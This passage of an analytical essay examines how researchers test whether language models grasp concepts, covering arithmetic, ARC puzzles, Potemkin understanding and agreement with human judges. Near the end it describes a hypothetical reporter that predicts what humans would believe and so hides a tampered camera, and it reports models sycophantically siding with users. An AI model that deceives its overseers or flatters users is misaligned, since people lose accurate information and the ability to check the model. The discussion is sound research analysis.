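The test combines two tasks, though, because a model has to decode the symbols before it can add. *Semantic Deception* (2025) describes a way to separate them. Each prompt uses one of five fixed sums, and only the dictionary of symbols changes, so any difference in scores between dictionaries must come from reading the symbols.

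Scores also fell much less for models trained on long written reasoning. On adding individual columns, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 20.4 to 0.1 per cent, while a version trained on such reasoning fell only from 45.5 to 39.6. Another language model assigned these scores, so they are rough, but the grading is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The difference shows that dependence on familiar digits isn't a fixed feature of such networks.

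Swapping the numbers in a sum tells us less than it seems to. By the loosest count that Yan and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-7B got *A* + *B* right and *B* + *A* wrong for 7,442 of 50,000 pairs, about 15 per cent. Its overall accuracy was 83 per cent. If its mistakes in the two orders were unrelated, this would happen for 0.83 × 0.17 of pairs, or about 14 per cent, so its error rate alone predicts roughly this many failures. The failures do suggest that the model's mistakes depended more on how the sum was written than on the carrying it required. Both orders require the same carries in the same columns, so a person who struggled with carrying would tend to get both wrong.

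Networks can learn that the order of the numbers in a sum doesn't matter. In *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024), a small model learned clock arithmetic, in which totals return to zero at 7 or 13. With 3,000 training examples, it memorised them and did poorly on new ones. With more examples, its accuracy passed 99 per cent, although it had seen far fewer than the nearly three million expressions possible in the version that returns to zero at 13. It did no better with "+" than with an invented sign.

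Yan and colleagues also found that many models got worse between four and six digits and then better between eight and ten. They think this shows that the models use different tricks for different lengths. But their figures for Qwen2.5-7B show little recovery. Its accuracy falls from 99 per cent at three digits to 79 at nine, levels off up to 13 digits and then falls further. A simpler explanation for uneven results is that many models read digits in groups. According to *AI-rithmetic* (2026), mistakes in lining up two numbers often recur at regular intervals as the numbers get longer, and this grouping may be the reason.

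### What the mistakes can show

The main dispute is whether a model that fails on long sums lacks the rule or has it and can't carry it out reliably. Researchers can sometimes tell which from the model's mistakes, but not from its score.

| Pattern of mistakes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Occasional slips, at about the same rate per column whatever the length | The model has the rule but sometimes fails to carry out a step |
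| The same mistake on every sum of a certain kind, even short ones | A deviant rule |
| Whole numbers shifted by a column | Trouble reading or lining up the numbers |
| Success up to the training length and almost none beyond it | A method that works only within that range |

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes a deviant rule that leaves recognisable mistakes, a shortcut for addition. Models write a total from left to right, but carries move from right to left. A model that uses the shortcut predicts each carry from only the next column. To write the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, it checks the tens, where 4 + 5 = 9, so it predicts no carry and writes 3. But the units add up to 12 and carry 1 into the tens, which then carry too. The shortcut therefore gives 302 instead of 402.

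With random digits, the shortcut gets about one digit in twenty wrong, so it would give the right total for roughly 80 per cent of five-digit sums and 20 per cent of 35-digit ones. Barman and colleagues expect the same gradual decline from a system that has the rule but runs short of resources, so the decline can't by itself show that a model has the rule. Short sums on which the shortcut fails, such as 147 + 255, can help, because a model that uses the shortcut will get all of them wrong, while one that makes occasional slips will get most of them right.

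Frontier models from 2025 seem to be closer to the second description. *AI-rithmetic* found that all the models it tested did badly as numbers got longer. Most of their mistakes came from shifting one of the numbers or getting a carry wrong in a column that comes to exactly 9 or 10. Together these made up 87.9 per cent of the errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9 per cent for GPT-5.

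The mistakes with carries largely fitted a pattern of independent slips. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability *p*, it gets *n* of them all right with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Borderline carries arise in columns that come to 9 or 10, which make up about 19 per cent of columns of random digits, so a 100-digit sum has about 19 of them. A slip rate of only 5 per cent would make more than 60 per cent of such sums wrong. A model with this pattern of mistakes has learned when to carry and usually does it, but a long sum gives it too many chances to slip.

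The same reasoning applies to the recursion test. If a model's chance of getting a column right doesn't depend on length, a 35-digit sum is like seven five-digit sums in a row. Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of the five-digit sums right, so it should get 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 48 per cent, of the 35-digit sums right. It got 39 per cent of those right, and 28 per cent of the 50-digit sums, where the prediction is 35 per cent. With 100 sums at each length, those differences are small enough to be mostly chance. Llama-3.1-70B should have got about 25 per cent of the 35-digit sums right but got none, so a constant error rate can't explain its results. The two models therefore seem to fail for different reasons, although both get worse as the numbers get longer.

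### Written working and tools

An accountant who can't add 35-digit numbers in her head can add them on paper. If a model also has the rule but has trouble applying it, writing out its steps should help. Saying that the model has the rule would then not be like saying that a big enough tortoise could outrun a hare, because the improvement would be observed rather than hypothetical.

Putting the rule in the prompt has had mixed results so far. When adding 35-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 26 per cent of sums right when it just gave the total, 14 per cent when it made a brief plan and worked step by step, and 39 per cent when the prompt included the procedure. In Yan and colleagues' study, prompts that stated the rules and gave examples made results worse. Qwen2.5-7B's score for carrying fell from 74 per cent to between 38 and 55 per cent, depending on the prompt, but was 72 per cent when the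 model explained its own method first.

Writing out steps helps only if one can do it reliably, and a person who wrote down the wrong carry half the time would do better to work in her head. The models whose performance fell least when Yan and colleagues changed the digits had been trained to reason in writing, whereas Barman and colleagues asked for written steps from models with their extended reasoning switched off. If a model fails with written steps, that is therefore good evidence that it can't use those steps, but much weaker evidence that it lacks the rule.

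An older result suggests the same thing. In *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried labelling the positions of digits, writing out detailed steps, and giving the model programs it could call, but none of these completely solved long addition. When a tutor demonstrated every step, the model got 100 per cent of sums right, even those longer than its training examples. The model could already carry out each small action, but needed to learn how to combine them.

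Many assistants can now write and run programs. A program that returns *a* + *b* gives the right total for numbers of any length the computer can handle. It is also better evidence about untested cases than a list of totals, because it contains no exception for numbers above 56 or for the digits 6835. But it mainly shows that the model recognized that the question calls for addition, since the computer does the adding. Recognizing this may be the most important part of grasping addition, since a shopkeeper who never adds by hand still knows what a total is. She also knows that two positive prices can't add up to less than either one, and a tester can check whether a model flags the error when its program returns such a total.

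### The rule behind a right answer

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to measure the ability to form new abstractions. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell note in *PotARCin* (2026) that recent reasoning models have come close to the maximum score on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, which prompted the release of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

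A high score doesn't show which rules a model used, because it counts only the final answers. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models to state their rule as well as give an answer. They used ConceptARC, which has 480 simpler puzzles about 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, top and bottom, or same and different. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 received the grids as rows of digits, each standing for a colour. The researchers judged whether each stated rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or one that didn't fit them.

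In one puzzle, the intended rule is to return the middle colour in a row. Each colour has a code number, and Claude's rule was to return the second smallest of the numbers that appear least often. This fitted every example and gave the right answer. In another puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini removed the two smallest shapes, using the colours' code numbers to break ties. That rule also fitted the examples, but it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

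With tools available, o3 got 75.6 per cent of the grids right, slightly more than people's 73 per cent. But about 27 per cent of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. Nearly a fifth of the people's rules were impossible to classify. Excluding those raises the human figure to about 9 per cent, still far below o3's.

The comparison favours people in one way, because they saw pictures and so couldn't have used the code numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if given rows of digits, which nobody has tested. They argue that a high score on such rows doesn't show that a model has the intended concept. In a preliminary test, they replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". GPT-5.2 scored 77 and 81 per cent in two runs on ARC-AGI-1 with digits, and 63 and 67 per cent with symbols.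 This drop is much smaller than the one Yan and colleagues found with relabelled sums, but the digits were only arbitrary names for colours, so replacing them shouldn't have lowered the scores.

A stated rule isn't always the one a model used, but in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked, the grid matched the rule, even when both were wrong. A bigger problem is that the rules weren't stable. When each model tried 48 puzzles three times, its rule got the same classification every time in only about 55 per cent of cases, so for many puzzles the model may have no single rule.

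Scores can also make a model look worse than it is. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures and could use tools, it got 29.2 per cent of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent. Without tools, it got only 5.6 per cent right. Running programs helped it read the pictures, but tools made almost no difference when the puzzles were given as rows of digits, which it could already read.

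Another approach is to test whether a model can use the same rule in several ways. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues asked five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to write each ARC rule as a program, recognise pairs of grids that follow it, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid. The three proprietary models solved 84 to 89 per cent of the ordinary puzzles, but the five models passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 per cent. Some of this drop is expected, because a model that passed each test 90 per cent of the time would pass all five about 59 per cent of the time if its failures were independent. On 50 new puzzles, the models scored 1 to 8 per cent. Nobody has measured how often ordinary people would pass all five tests.

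A simpler test is to ask for more than one answer under the same rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of the usual one to three. The best of the open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 per cent of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. On the puzzles where Qwen3.5-27B got at least one grid wrong, it got more than half of the grids right on average. It had usually found an approach that worked on some of the grids. Telling careless copying from a rule that is only nearly right would require checking whether the grids it got wrong had anything in common.

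## Whether a model's definitions match its own use of a concept

Beger and colleagues asked models to state their rules because a right answer can come from a wrong rule. A model can also state a rule correctly and be unable to use it. Someone who has the concept of a threat should be able to say what a threat is, tell one from a complaint, write one for a crime novel, and make one harmless by changing a few words. If all four abilities draw on a single concept, they should be consistent with one another.

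A definition is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence. A model's training text includes dictionaries and textbooks, so it may be able to define "threat" just by continuing a familiar sentence. Being unable to define a word matters less. Child clearly knew how to use "cometh" when he recognized that "cometh the caring people" was wrong, even though he couldn't yet say why.

### Keystone questions

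Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a short exam can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner can catch the mistake with one well-chosen poem.

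"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" starts with all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation *f* labels each piece 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. *F*<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people can have, and *F*<sub>l</sub> is the set that language models can have. A keystone set is a smallest set of pieces for which *f*\* is the only interpretation in *F*<sub>h</sub> that labels every piece correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding" if its interpretation matches *f*\* on the keystone set but differs from it elsewhere. The term refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

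Suppose people misunderstand "haiku" in only two ways: some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three-line poem counts. Both groups would accept a 5-8-5 poem, so anyone who rejects it must have the right interpretation, and this one question is a keystone. But a model might accept only 5-7-5 poems without a question mark. It would reject the 5-8-5 poem and pass the test without having the right interpretation.

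Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests of models if *F*<sub>l</sub> = *F*<sub>h</sub>, meaning that models can misunderstand the concept in exactly the ways people do. A weaker condition is enough, namely that every way a model can misunderstand the concept is also a way people do. As the quus example showed, we can't assume that a network meets this weaker condition.

### Using 32 concepts

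The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They used a correct definition as the keystone and then set three tasks:

- In classification, the model said whether an example was an instance of the concept. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games that economics students had written, and 40 Reddit posts that psychologists had labelled.
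- In generation, it wrote an instance that met extra conditions, such as a haiku about friendship that includes the word "shield".
- In editing, it changed or completed an example so that it became an instance, or stopped being one.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, but then often failed to use them. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete a poem whose lines ended in "out", "frost", a blank and "lost". The blank needed to rhyme with "out", but GPT-4o wrote "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that they don't rhyme.

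It seems too strong to say, as Mancoridis and colleagues do, that no human would give this combination of answers. "Soft" sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", and someone in a hurry might match the wrong lines. But a person who knew the scheme would probably notice the mistake when rereading the poem, and it would be odd for her to keep making mistakes like this.

### How to read the rates

The study reports "potemkin rates", which are easy to misread because the classification rates are on a different scale from the others. The table gives the published classification rate, followed by the percentage of wrong answers on each task for concepts the model had defined correctly.

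| Model | Published classification rate | Wrong classifications (%) | Wrong generated examples (%) | Wrong edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.54 | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33 | 62 | 52 |
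| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

A model that guesses gets half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. The overall rate of 0.55 therefore means the models got 72.5 per cent of the questions right. Socket, a software security company, listed 55 per cent as one of the rates at which models "failed", which most readers would take to mean that they got more than half wrong. One table in the conference version of the study gives the overall rate as 0.44, but the seven models' rates average 0.55.

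The researchers doubled only the classification rates. Gemini 2.0's published rate for generating examples in game theory is 1.00, with a standard error of zero, which makes sense if all its examples were wrong but not if half of them were. One critic, who complained that the doubling inflates the results, mistakenly halved every rate, which reduced the error rates for generation and editing to 20 per cent.

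Doubling the error rate makes sense if a model either knows the answer to a question or guesses. If it knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, and twice its error rate is 1 − *k*, the share that it guessed. A doubled rate of 0.55 would then mean that the models guessed on 55 per cent of the questions. But a model with a slightly wrong concept isn't guessing, so the plain error rate is safer.

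### What went wrong

Some of the errors may have little to do with how well a model understands the concepts. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of psychological biases, but its classifications of the Reddit posts differed from the labels 31 per cent of the time. A model that misunderstood these biases should have written bad examples too. Each post's label was the majority view of three psychologists, so the model could be marked wrong for agreeing with the one who was outvoted.

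The game theory examples often had to meet difficult numerical conditions, such as an equilibrium in which a player chooses an action with a particular probability. Gemini 2.0 failed every time, although it classified 82 per cent of other people's examples correctly. One condition for a symmetric game seems impossible as worded, because it required every payoff to be different, and two players who make the same choice in a symmetric game get the same payoff.

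Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people for comparison. Instead, they chose examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't typically make. Some examples are convincing, such as a model offering "glow" and "leather" as a slant rhyme, a pair of words that sound similar without fully rhyming. Others are less convincing. To illustrate the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much other people notice you, a model wrote a line in which the speaker feels that all eyes are on her but knows they probably aren't. Presumably the researchers rejected this line because the speaker realizes her feeling is probably wrong, but plenty of people would have written something similar.

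They also considered whether giving a correct definition is too easy a test of understanding. In a simulation, they required up to four correct classifications as well, and then checked whether a model got ten further questions about the concept right. The chance that it got all ten right rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications. They call this a modest gain, but it also suggests that the models probably used some concepts almost perfectly and others badly. If the errors had been spread evenly, a model with a 72.5 per cent chance of getting each question right would have got all ten right only about 4 per cent of the time, however many it had already answered.

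### Whether a model accepts its own examples

The researchers also tested whether the models had consistent but slightly wrong concepts or conflicting ones. They asked nine models, including two more that reason before answering, to write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. Each model then judged its own examples in a separate query.

These published scores are also double the share of cases in which the models contradicted themselves. That share was 11 per cent overall. It was 32 per cent for GPT-4o and about 31 per cent for Claude 3.5, but only 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5 per cent for o3-mini. The ABAB example is therefore more typical of GPT-4o than of models in general.

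This test is easy to run because it needs no outside judge, but it measures whether a model's concept is stable, not whether it is right. A model that counted only violence as a threat would pass. It would write violent threats and later label them as threats, and if it offered the polite blackmail as an example of a message without a threat, it would later label that the same way. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3 but got more of its edits wrong.

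Mancoridis and colleagues then extended the test to questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for models. When a model answered a question correctly, it wrote and answered five related questions. It also wrote a subtly wrong version of each answer, then graded both versions. The models misgraded 31 per cent of the answers, either rejecting one they had written as correct or accepting one they had written as wrong. The study reports this as a rate of 0.62.

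In one case, a Claude model wrote a question about two people, where the grandfather of one person's father was the brother of the grandfather of the other person's mother. The model answered that the two were third cousins, then wrongly graded this answer as incorrect. Their great-grandfathers were brothers, so they share great-great-grandparents, as third cousins do.

The researchers call their rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because any disagreement means the model went wrong as author or as grader, and some mistakes it makes in both roles go unnoticed. But the model could also go wrong without misunderstanding the concept, by miscounting generations or by introducing an "error" that left the answer correct. It is therefore safer to treat the rate as a measure of how often something went wrong than as a lower bound on misunderstanding.

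### No concept, a different concept or an unstable one

People can also misapply a concept they define correctly. Physics teachers often meet students who can state Newton's first law but think that a puck sliding on frictionless ice needs a steady push to keep moving. So even in people, a correct definition doesn't establish understanding unless the examiner can tell that they haven't just memorised it.

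Such a student might have memorised the words without understanding them. He might have a different concept of force, in which case he will make the same mistake about pucks, carts and spacecraft. Or he might understand the law when he has time to think but get muddled in an exam. A teacher can find out which by looking at his mistakes and giving him help. The staff could do the same with a model that defines "threat" perfectly but doesn't flag the polite blackmail.

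| Test | Memorised definition, no concept | Only violence counts | Unstable concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the blackmail in several wordings | The verdict depends on familiar words | Never flags it | Sometimes flags it |
| Write ten new threats | Mostly copies familiar ones | All are violent | Most are threats, but some aren't |
| Judge its own ten examples later | The verdicts depend on familiar words | Accepts them all | Rejects some good ones |
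| Judge the blackmail again, with time to reason | Still depends on familiar words | Still doesn't flag it | Usually flags it |

Potemkin rates don't separate these possibilities, since all of them predict a good definition and poor use. The formal framework doesn't help much either, because it gives each model a single interpretation *f*. That fits the model that recognises only violence, but not GPT-4o, which treated "soft" as completing the rhyme when it wrote the poem and as not rhyming when it judged the words. The definition of potemkin understanding therefore leaves out a kind of failure that the researchers themselves found.

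The study gives good evidence that a correct definition from one of these models was a poor guide to whether it could use the concept, and that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 applied some concepts inconsistently. It doesn't show that they had no concept behind their definitions, since they did much better than chance at classification.

### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the study on models from 2026, but several related tests include newer models. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge correct and falsified definitions. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.2 caught 96.2 per cent of the false definitions but also rejected 83.7 per cent of the correct ones. With equal numbers of each, it would have got about 56 per cent right, barely better than guessing. Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning, accepted 74.6 per cent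 of the correct definitions but also accepted too many false ones.

A model that tends to reject definitions, even correct ones, could seem to lack a concept that it has. A tester could check for this by showing the model a correct and a false definition together and asking which is better. If GPT-5.2 usually chose the correct one, it would be able to tell the two apart but would be too strict when judging a definition on its own.

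*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares direct questions about what someone knows with questions that require using that knowledge. A direct question might be whether a shopper knows that a sealed tin is empty, and an applied one whether she will pay for it. The gap in performance was large on one benchmark but varied between models and tasks. Better prompts or further training narrowed the gap. Where a prompt was enough, the model probably already had what it needed but had failed to use it. Improvement from training is harder to interpret because the model may have learned something new.

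*KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models on Korean-language questions that required the same knowledge at each level but made it harder to apply. For three Korean models, failures to apply knowledge rose from 37.3 per cent of all failures at the lowest level to 76.9 per cent at the highest. When the prompt supplied the knowledge, all but one of the eight models got at least 83 per cent right at the middle level, but their scores at the highest level ranged from 63 to 94 per cent. Having the facts, like being able to recite a definition, was therefore not always enough to use them correctly. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) found that in two of five trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stated the rules of an invented physical world correctly and then dropped or distorted one when rewriting them for use.

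### Words invented for the model

All these tests use words that people have already defined, so a model can recite a definition it has read. A word that nobody has used before avoids this problem. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes how, in 2025, John Hewitt and colleagues taught models such words from examples and then asked what the words meant.

A model represents each word by a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word, "~concept", and adjusted only its numbers. In an early experiment with Gemma-3-4B, they trained these numbers on requests that ended with "Give me a ~concept answer", paired with very short, single-sentence answers. They then asked the model for synonyms of "~concept".

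One of the model's suggestions was "lack", which seemed plainly wrong to the researchers, who had expected something like "short" or "concise". But when they asked for a tiramisu recipe and then for "a lack answer", the model named three ingredients in one-word sentences and added "Repeat." This check, which they call plug-in evaluation, replaces the new word with the model's description of it and tests whether the model still behaves the same way. "Lack" did better than asking for a single-sentence answer, which didn't produce the same terse tone. It also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a different and much larger model.

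In the Potemkin study, the models defined concepts well but used them badly. Here, the model used the new word well and gave a definition that looked bad but worked. The researchers had thought of the training examples as single-sentence answers, but the model had also picked up that they were terse. Both descriptions fit the examples, just as both plus and quus fit a list of small sums, and the odd synonym helped reveal the difference.

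Plug-in evaluation shows that a description has the right effect on a model, but not that it means the right thing to people. A person asked for "a lack answer" would have no idea what to write. Testing whether the model's description expresses a concept that people share would require giving it to a person and seeing whether she wrote the same kind of answer as the model.

The models can also write longer descriptions, which are easier for people to check. When the researchers trained a new word on incorrect answers, Gemma described the answers as incomplete or incoherent, with missing words or random characters. That is a poor description of a confident but false answer, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy." Hewitt and colleagues say they don't yet know when models can describe what they have learned. They leave open whether models are less likely to do this when the task is less closely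 tied to particular words.

The charity could train a new word on the messages that staff have flagged and ask its model what the word means. If the answer was "messages that threaten someone with injury", the staff would have a reason to test the model on blackmail, even if nobody had thought of the physical-harm rule. But the answer would show how the model extends those examples, which might not match its concept of a threat. If every threat in the examples was violent, even a model with the same concept as the staff might give that answer.

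## Whether agreement with human judges comes from the concept or from predicting the judges

Outside arithmetic, most tests of whether a model has a concept compare its answers with those of human judges. The model may agree with the judges because it applies the same concept, or because it has learned what they tend to accept. Before asking which, we need to know how closely they agree, and the percentage of matching answers can be a poor measure of that.

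### Agreement and chance

Suppose judges read 100 messages and call 5 of them threats. A model that never flags anything agrees with them on 95 of the 100. The psychologist Jacob Cohen devised a measure in 1960, now called Cohen's kappa, that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the model and the judges would agree if each flagged messages at their usual rate, regardless of content. The judges leave 95 per cent of messages unflagged and the model leaves all of them unflagged, so expected agreement is 0.95 × 1, or 0.95. Observed agreement is also 0.95, which makes kappa 0.

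A second model flags 3 of the 5 threats and wrongly flags 2 other messages. It agrees with the judges on 96 messages, only one more than the model that flags nothing. But the second model and the judges each flag 5 per cent of messages, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.05² + 0.95², or 0.905. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), about 0.58.

Kappa is useful for detecting a model that does nothing, but much worse at detecting a deviant rule. In the charity's inbox of 1,000 messages, the physical-harm rule has a kappa of about 0.95 and the hostile-word shortcut about 0.87. Researchers commonly treat anything above 0.8 as very good agreement. Like a percentage, kappa reflects how many disagreements there are but not what they have in common, which in this case is the evidence of a deviant rule.

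### When the judges disagree

In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski studied human disagreement using five popular collections of sentence pairs, where people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports that the collections had high overall agreement scores, but people disagreed persistently about particular examples. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that such disagreements follow reproducible patterns and come from legitimate differences in interpretation, so it is a mistake to treat them all as noise.

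*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) lists ten sources of disagreement, which fall under uncertain sentence meaning, incomplete guidelines and annotator behaviour. For example, without a guideline to follow, people who understand English would disagree about whether a text that mentions technological advances implies advances in electronics. Clearer guidelines could settle some cases by specifying which answer to give. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* found that its annotators often disagreed because they had trouble imagining a scenario other than the first one they thought of, and suggests that they might reach a consensus by describing their scenarios to one another.

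Disagreement among judges limits how well any model can score and changes what a high score means. Suppose the judges all agree about 80 messages out of 100 and split 70 to 30 on each of the other 20. Two judges picked at random will agree on an average of 80 + 20 × (0.7² + 0.3²), or 91.6 messages. A model that always gives the majority's answer will agree with a randomly picked judge on an average of 80 + 20 × 0.7, or 94. The model agrees with the judges more than they agree with one another, and it could do this by predicting the majority vote. A thoughtful clerk who sides with the minority on all 20 would average only 86, but might understand what a threat is as well as anyone.

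Some researchers try to predict the whole distribution of people's answers. This is a fairer target than a single answer, because someone who understands the word "threat" usually knows which cases are open to dispute. But a pollster could also predict that people will split 70–30 over a message without having any view on whether it is a threat.

### Judgements of similarity

Another approach is to test whether a model relates concepts to one another as people do, without relying on verdicts on single cases. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, did this mainly with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It was a base model, so training on people's approval can't explain the results.

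The researchers showed the model example descriptions paired with words, then a new description for which it had to supply the word. For instance, "Earth's natural satellite" should lead to "moon". With 24 examples, the model gave exactly the right word 89 per cent of the time. The researchers also tried including an example that paired the description being tested with a wrong word. The model repeated the wrong word when this was the only example, but it increasingly gave the right one as they added correct examples of other concepts, so it was doing more than copying the nearest match.

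Xu and colleagues then took the list of numbers that the network computed from each description, and used the distance between two lists as a measure of how similar the model's concepts were. They compared these distances with three kinds of human judgement:

- ratings of how similar the words in a pair are
- choices of the odd one out from pictures of three objects
- the sorting of objects into categories such as animals and food

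Two older methods served as a comparison. Word vectors give each word one fixed list of numbers, and sense vectors give each meaning of a word its own list.

| Human judgements | Llama 3 | Sense vectors | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Odd one out (% predicted) | 52.4 | 49.7 | 43.5 |
| Categories (% predicted) | 90.6 | 85.1 | 77.9 |

Random guessing would correctly predict a third of the odd-one-out choices. People don't all make the same choices, so Xu and colleagues estimate that no method could predict more than 67.7 per cent. Llama 3's score was therefore about 56 per cent of the way from guessing to that maximum, and the score for sense vectors was 48 per cent of the way.

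This is good evidence that a system can learn much of how people's concepts relate to one another just by predicting text, as Piantadosi and Hill claimed. The model did worst where people's choices depended on colour or texture, as we should expect if some concepts require sensory experience. However, the people saw pictures and the model had only descriptions, so it may have lacked information about the objects shown. Xu and colleagues compare the gap to the situation of people blind from birth, who mostly have to infer what colour things are.

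A model could match people's similarity judgments and still draw a concept's boundary in a different place. Two clerks might agree that blackmail is more like a threat of violence than like a complaint about a lost form, although only one of them calls blackmail a threat. Sense vectors, which can't follow instructions, also did nearly as well as Llama 3 at picking the odd one out. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model doesn't necessarily use these representations when it writes ordinary text, so the match may have little to do with how it responds to a particular instruction.

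### What is true and what a judge would believe

Developers train assistants on people's approval, but people sometimes approve of wrong answers or reject correct ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this could matter even if the training data contains none of these mistakes.

They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. If the system predicts the misleading picture because it has predicted what the thief will do, it in some sense has the information that the diamond is gone. To get that information, the developers train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on scenes simple enough for people to be confident of the answer.

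Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. In the training scenes people believe the truth, so the two reporters give identical answers and training can't favour either. When the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is there.

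The direct translator and the human simulator differ much as plus and quus do, but the difference is harder to test. A teacher who suspects that a student is using quus can ask for 68 + 57 because she knows the answer. The human simulator goes wrong only where people are mistaken, so they will mark its wrong answers as correct. Mistakes in the training data also favor the simulator. If 200 out of 10,000 labels are wrong in ways that the simulator can predict, training penalizes the direct translator for 200 correct answers and the simulator for none.

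Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training would produce a human simulator. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method with one plausible way of failing. They also give a reason for optimism: if a system has already worked out what is going on, reporting it directly might be the most natural thing for the system to do.

A human simulator may use the relevant concepts to predict the judges, or it may predict them without those concepts. Consider a clerk who flags only the messages he expects his manager to call threats. When he notices a threat that is too subtle for her to recognize, he leaves it unflagged. He may know exactly what a threat is, and may even need to know it to predict her so well, but he is answering a different question from the one she asked. Another clerk might predict her verdicts from the length of a message and the time it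 arrived, without understanding any of it. Good agreement over many unfamiliar messages makes it less likely that a system works like the second clerk, but it does not distinguish the first clerk from one who answers truthfully.

### Flattery

Researchers can't easily test a model on facts that nobody knows, but they can keep the facts the same and change what the user would like to hear. Excessive agreement with users, or flattery of them, is usually called sycophancy.

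*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51 per cent of cases. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes one writer who had hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

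These results alone don't show that the models adjusted their judgements to please the user. A model with more lenient standards than Reddit's would also clear many of the writers, whoever was asking. A better test presents the same quarrel twice, once from each side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses "moral sycophancy" to mean taking the user's side, whichever side that is, and points out that this requires inconsistent moral judgements. That is true if supporting one person means blaming the other, but a model that judged neither person to be at fault could clear both without contradicting itself. The tester should therefore also ask who was to blame.

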